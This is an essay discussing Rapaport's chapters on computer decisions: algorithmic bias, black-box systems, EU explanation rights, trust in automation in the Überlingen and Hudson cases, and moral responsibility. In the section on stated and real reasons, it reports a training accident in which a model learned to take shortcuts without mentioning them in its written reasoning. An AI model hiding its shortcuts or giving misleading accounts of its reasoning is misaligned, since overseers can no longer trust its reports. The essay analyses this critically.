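The program is right 70% of the time for each group, but harmless people in group A are twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as harmless people in group B. Researchers can find this disparity without seeing the formula if they break the program's record down by group and type of error. Finding the cause is harder, and in ProPublica's case the company kept its formulas secret. Rapaport also quotes the economist Sendhil Mullainathan's view that "biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people", but someone needs access to an algorithm to fix it.

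Secrecy and black-box algorithms are different problems. A court can order a company to disclose a secret formula, but disclosure may not help if even the programmers cannot follow how the system turns input into a decision. Rapaport contrasts a typical board-game program, which has explicit rules and a tree of possible moves, with AlphaGo, a Go program that relied almost entirely on neural networks and machine learning. A programmer could easily adapt the typical program to explain its moves, but people could hardly check AlphaGo's reasoning, even though it played extremely well.

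Some black-box algorithms do certain tasks better than algorithms that can explain themselves, and Rapaport suggests that both kinds are needed. He asks whether laws should require explanations and so rule out black boxes, but leaves the question open.

### What European law requires

Rapaport says the European Union has given people a right to an explanation of decisions computers make about them. The law he has in mind, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's highest court clarified what that phrase means.

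The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit standing automatically and found it insufficient. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her the required information, and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked what the firm had to do in practice.

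According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise and intelligible explanation. If a firm believes the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

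This is stricter than Rapaport's definition of a rational algorithm, which an algorithm can meet if experts can study it. Under the judgment, the person affected must be able to understand the explanation and use it to challenge the decision.

Under *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, people also have a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III. It applies when a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, it applies even if a human took part in the decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions.

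It is less clear when people can use this right. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which therefore appears to have applied since August 2026. But the amended timetable, in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, also delays nearly all the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A company could argue that nobody can claim the explanation until those rules apply.

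Neither law bans black-box algorithms as such. A company that uses one still has to explain its decisions, and it may be tempted to give a plausible explanation without knowing whether it is true.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Rapaport warns that misleading justifications may be worse than none. Such justifications have become a larger part of the problem since he wrote, because language models readily give reasons in ordinary words although they are built on neural networks. He notes that a computer would have to give a "plausible" answer when asked why it did something in order to pass the Turing Test, in which it tries to pass for human in conversation. Although a plausible answer is enough for that, anyone relying on a justification needs it to be accurate.

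Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a case in which this reasoning became a less reliable account of what a model did. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty meant for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by not writing about a shortcut it took. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

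The training accident shows that training can make a model's written reasoning look better while making it less accurate. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had mostly stopped taking shortcuts. A single accident can't show how often models give misleading reasons in fields such as medicine or lending.

People's explanations of their own behavior can be unreliable too. Rapaport found, when teaching his son to drive, that he made turns by instinct and had to watch himself before he could give instructions. His explanation was a reconstruction and could have been wrong, but his son could test the instructions on the road.

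Decisions under fuzzy standards can't be tested this way. A successful bettor's record is good evidence of his skill even if he gives false reasons for his choices, but when a program that grades essays gives false reasons, people lose their main evidence that it grades well. Misleading justifications are therefore most damaging for decisions under fuzzy standards, which is also where Moor gives justifications the most weight.

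People can check some stated reasons without opening the black box. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result, and the same comparison can test an explanation. Suppose a program's stated reason for rejecting a loan applicant is that her income of €1,800 a month was too low. The lender runs the application again with an income of €3,000 and gets another rejection, then restores the original income, changes only her postal code, and gets an approval. Her income cannot be the whole explanation, and her address mattered. The test is less conclusive when factors interact, because changing one at a time may miss a combination that matters. It also requires access to the program, which applicants usually don't have.

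## Who has the final say and who is accountable

Rapaport often leaves questions about trusting computers to his readers, but in Section 17.2 he insists that people must decide for themselves whether to believe one. Logicians warn against the appeal to authority, the mistake of inferring that something is true just because an authority says so. Rapaport thinks people may still rely on an authority, even a computer, "as long as the final decision is yours". They should also be able and willing to question the authority so that they understand its reasons.

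Rapaport says that people must decide whether to "trust the computer", which could mean deciding once or deciding each time it gives a result. Suppose a hospital buys a program that calculates drug doses. On a strict reading, a doctor has to approve every dose. On a looser reading, the doctors test the program, decide to trust it and let it set doses from then on, and they remain responsible only for deciding whether to keep using it.

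In Section 17.5, Rapaport leans toward the strict reading and credits the idea to Moor. According to Rapaport, Moor suggests that people should let computers make the decisions that computers can make at least as well as humans, but should stay free to follow or refuse those decisions, as they are with advice from a doctor or lawyer.

Moor's paper sets no such general condition. He rejects a universal right to override computers, imagining a case in which accidents soar when drivers overrule the computer. Drivers in that case would not get to accept or reject its decisions. But he insists that people keep asking whether a computer is competent and whether using it serves their values, which implies that they should be ready to take a decision back from it.

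According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Arthur Kuflik distinguishes the ability to override a computer case by case from the ability to override it through periodic reviews. Moor's argument defeats a universal right to override case by case, but it doesn't count against overriding through periodic reviews.

People with a case-by-case veto can also fail to use good advice, or follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors who use AI. In the review's only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors had the final say, and they would have scored higher on these cases by deferring to GPT-4. The trial used written cases, though, so it doesn't show that a model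 would do as well with real patients. In another trial, wrong advice from a model misled even doctors who had training in AI.

Rapaport admits that people will sometimes lack the time or expertise to evaluate the options, so his demand is less absolute than it first sounds.

### Keeping the skill

When his son was learning to drive, Rapaport wanted him to know how and when to slow down on a highway before he relied on the car's "dynamic cruise control", which adjusted its speed automatically. The laser-controlled system in Rapaport's 2008 Toyota didn't work when the windshield wipers were on or the car ahead was dirty, so a driver who had never learned to slow down without it would have been in trouble whenever it rained.

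That advice assumes that people keep a skill after they stop using it. The best-known evidence against this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to point out possible growths. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

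*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes several objections to the study *Endoscopist deskilling risk*. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study included only 19 doctors. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used the AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9%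 to 39.5% while using it. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but this was no real improvement on the first phase once the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

This trial is reassuring but not conclusive. A fall to roughly 23% among the experienced doctors is still within its margin of error. The AI also hadn't measurably improved their results, so they may never have come to depend on it.

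Rapaport's demand also depends on people knowing when to trust the computer. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) is an interview study of recruiters who used generative AI. Some junior recruiters feared that they could no longer do parts of their job without it, and some recruiters handed over tasks without thinking much about which ones. Interviews can't show how common this is. But someone who has stopped choosing when to delegate no longer makes the final decision in any useful sense, even if their employer says they do.

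*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that involving a worker who performs worse than the AI builds the worker's skill but lowers the quality or quantity of the work. If doctors stayed in practice by doing every fifth examination without a helpful AI, some of those patients would be worse off.

Rapaport doesn't seem to think that every skill is worth maintaining. He notes that elevators once needed human operators, and doubts that any of us would know what to do if an automatic one failed. The case for staying in practice is strongest where somebody has to take over immediately. A driver whose cruise control fails in fast traffic has to act at once, but passengers in a stopped elevator can usually wait for a technician.

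### The collision at Überlingen

Emergencies are a hard test for Rapaport's demand, and he describes two in Section 17.7. On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on the two planes. In Rapaport's account, the airliner's collision-avoidance system told the pilot to fly over the other aircraft, a tired and overworked air traffic controller told him to fly under it, and the pilot followed the controller's instruction.

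Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) confirms most of this in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), but the order of events matters:

1. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly.
2. Seven seconds later, as they began to descend, the system told them to climb. At the same moment, the Boeing's system told its crew to descend, and they obeyed.
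3. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system said "climb". The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.
4. The controller repeated his instruction, and both aircraft kept descending until they hit each other.

The Tupolev's crew had therefore already started to obey one instruction when a contrary one arrived. Rapaport quotes the science reporter George Johnson's explanation that pilots trust a human being who wants to keep them safe. That may have played a part, but the crew's operations manual also gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found the international rules on the system incomplete and partly contradictory.

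According to the report, the controller was working alone at two workstations because his company tolerated letting the second controller rest during quiet nights. Technical work had left him without a visual warning of conflicts, and he didn't know it was missing. Calling him "overworked" is fair, but "tired" is less certain, since he had been on duty for about three and a half hours after 22 hours off.

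Rapaport's contrast between a mistaken human and a rational computer also leaves out the other aircraft. Both had been flying at about 36,000 feet, and they collided at 34,890. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had followed their computers, the aircraft would have moved apart. They collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed the computer. This doesn't excuse the controller, who gave his instruction too late to guarantee the required distance between the aircraft.

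The strict version of Rapaport's demand would not have saved anyone, because the Tupolev's crew already had the final decision, and the copilot did question it. They had about 35 seconds to work out whether to believe the controller or the system. The BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow the system even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. Under such a rule, people decide beforehand to trust the computer, when they have time to examine it, and the pilot keeps only a narrow right to refuse.

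### The landing on the Hudson

Rapaport's contrasting case is the US Airways jet that came down on the Hudson River on January 15, 2009, after birds damaged both engines. He cites the journalist William Langewiesche's argument that the real hero was the aircraft, with its computerized "fly by wire" controls. Rapaport infers that the pilot's heroism was due to "his willingness to accept the computer's decision". On his University at Buffalo course page, Rapaport had listed two reviews with contrasting opinions of Langewiesche's book, but Section 17.7 gives only Langewiesche's side.

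The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, reports in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* that all 155 people got out, five with serious injuries. The board concluded that the captain's own decision to choose the river over an airport gave the people on board the best chance of survival. Its conclusions, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reproduces in *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025), don't describe him accepting a computer's decision.

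The computer's protections did help by keeping the aircraft from stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. But they were fully available partly because the captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a backup source of electricity, even though the crew couldn't finish the emergency checklist.

The protections also had a drawback. Just before touchdown, a pilot raises the nose to soften the landing. According to the NTSB's report, as quoted on a pilots' forum in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, the system weakened the captain's last pulls on the control stick, so the nose rose less than it could have. The same protections let him pull the stick all the way back without risking a stall. The board also traced the hard landing to the captain's trouble keeping up his airspeed, which was partly due to stress and a heavy workload.

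"Accept" is therefore the wrong word for what the captain did, because the protections limited what his controls could do whether or not he agreed, and gave him no recommendation to accept. If Langewiesche is right about how much they mattered, the landing is better evidence for Moor's view that people are sometimes safer with a computer they can't override than for the value of taking a computer's advice.

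Another finding supports Rapaport's wish to be able to question computers. The engines' electronic control system could not alert the crew that the engines were beyond restarting, so the pilots spent valuable time trying to restart them. In Section 17.5, Rapaport quotes the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who describes the systems that land airplanes as "combinations of computers and people". That description fits the Hudson landing better than calling either the pilot or the computer the hero.

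### APACHE and the doctor's agency

Batya Friedman and Peter H. Kahn, Jr., whose work Rapaport assigned alongside Moor's, worry about how such combinations affect the people in them. They argue that only humans can be morally responsible for what they do. They conclude that designers should not reduce people to "merely mechanical" roles that weaken their sense of agency, or present computers as agents with beliefs, desires or intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they prefer systems that recommend an action and let a person decide whether to take it.

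Friedman and Kahn's case study is APACHE, a computer system that can decide when to withhold life support. They accept it as an aid to doctors, but fear that doctors who use it may feel less like moral agents. If it performs well, doctors may rely on it more and begin to yield to its decisions.

Rapaport asks why a computer would make doctors feel less responsible for a decision to withhold life support. He suggests that neither a textbook on the subject nor a human expert would do so. Doctors would be remiss if they didn't consult such sources, so perhaps they would also be remiss if they ignored an expert computer. He even asks why it would be bad for them to yield to a system with a good record.

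Rapaport is right that consulting a computer need not weaken anyone's agency, but Friedman and Kahn worry about deferring to one, and there the comparison is weaker. A textbook may say that treatment rarely helps patients with a certain combination of organ failures, but the doctor still has to judge whether this patient fits the description and what to do about it. APACHE can give a verdict on the particular patient. A human expert can do that too, but the expert can also answer for the advice. If a doctor defers to APACHE and no longer feels that the decision was theirs, nobody may feel responsible for it.

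A doctor who feels less responsible is still just as responsible, but could be less careful, which is one answer to Rapaport's question about why yielding would be bad. Another follows from his own demand, because a doctor who approves every recommendation without thinking has the final decision only on paper. Yielding could still save lives if the system is very accurate, but then the hospital should admit that it has given the computer the power to decide.

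A doctor's responsibility also depends on their freedom to disagree. K. Cass, a philosopher discussed in the encyclopedia, argues that expert users are less responsible when a policy forces them to follow the system's advice or when they lack relevant information. If a hospital punished doctors for departing from APACHE, its managers would be answerable for the results.

Friedman and Kahn's basic premise, that computers lack intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about something), is more controversial. They rely on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book for answering Chinese messages so well that outsiders think the person understands them. He concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding. Rapaport rejects that conclusion in Chapter 18, arguing that a system could understand language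 by manipulating symbols if the symbols were connected in the right way. He therefore has a reason to doubt that computers must always lack what moral agency requires.

Rapaport also questions Friedman and Kahn's rule that computers should not pose as agents. He draws on Dennett's view that people understand some computers best by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires, and doubts that those computers could avoid seeming to be agents. But a chess player can predict a program's next move by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen without thinking it could be blamed for losing. Friedman and Kahn could allow such talk and still object to a medical program that says "I've decided", because that wording invites people to blame the program instead of those who built and used it.

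### Who answers for a computer's decision

Moor says computers are causally, but not legally or morally, responsible for their decisions. "One cannot sue a computer," he writes. He concludes that people have a continuing responsibility to ask two questions whenever a computer makes decisions. The first is how competent the computer is and how that competence has been demonstrated. The second is why, given our basic goals and values, a computer should decide in this situation instead of a human.

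Moor thinks pressures such as economic incentives could easily stop people from asking whether a computer or a person should make a given decision. The result could be dehumanizing, whether computers end up making decisions that people should make or people end up making decisions that computers should make. He even suggests that nonhuman decision makers may make some of the most humanistic decisions.

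Moor doesn't say who has to ask his questions. In Section 17.9, Rapaport asks whether moral responsibility for a computer's decision lies with the computer, the human who accepts the decision or the human who programmed it. Überlingen shows that this list is too short, because the causes the BFU identified include the company's night staffing and the rules on using the system. The BFU's job, however, was to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Ladd held that one person's responsibility doesn't cancel anyone else's. A manager therefore can't escape responsibility by pointing to the programmer, and a programmer can't escape it by pointing to the user.

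Moor could leave the computer off the list because he discusses only computers that are not persons. Rapaport says in Section 17.8 that computers are not persons "at least, not yet", so he has to consider what would make one a person.

Chapter 19 separates the biological category of being human from the moral or legal category of being a person. Rapaport reviews several definitions of a person. The 17th-century philosopher John Locke thought that a person is a thinking being that can reason, reflect and recognize itself as the same being at different times. The bioethicist Joseph Fletcher's list of a person's characteristics includes self-control, a sense of time, concern for others and curiosity. Rapaport thinks it is "not unreasonable" to expect that an AI could have some or all such characteristics.

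He then spends more time on what people might owe such an AI than on what it would owe them. He discusses whether it would have a right to refuse its work and whether creating it would be an immoral experiment. In Section 19.6, he returns briefly to the AI's own responsibility. He suggests that a programmed being may not be free, in which case it would be amoral, like a pencil, but he declines to investigate whether humans have free will. He also mentions the philosopher Eric Dietrich's proposal to build robots that are morally better than people. He does not explain in these discussions when a computer would become accountable for a decision.

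Becoming a person would not be enough to make a computer morally responsible for its decisions. A three-year-old is a person, but nobody holds a three-year-old morally responsible in the way they would an adult. Legal responsibility doesn't require a mind like a human's. A court can make a corporation, Rapaport's example of a legal person that is not human, pay for harm whether or not it has beliefs or regrets. Lawmakers could give a computer the same status, but a victim who sued it would get nothing unless it had money or insurance, and its owner might use the arrangement to avoid paying.

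Moor's questions would still matter even if a computer could be fully responsible. Surgeons are persons, and patients can sue them, but hospitals still check their competence before letting them operate. Being able to blame someone afterwards doesn't show that they were the right one to make the decision.
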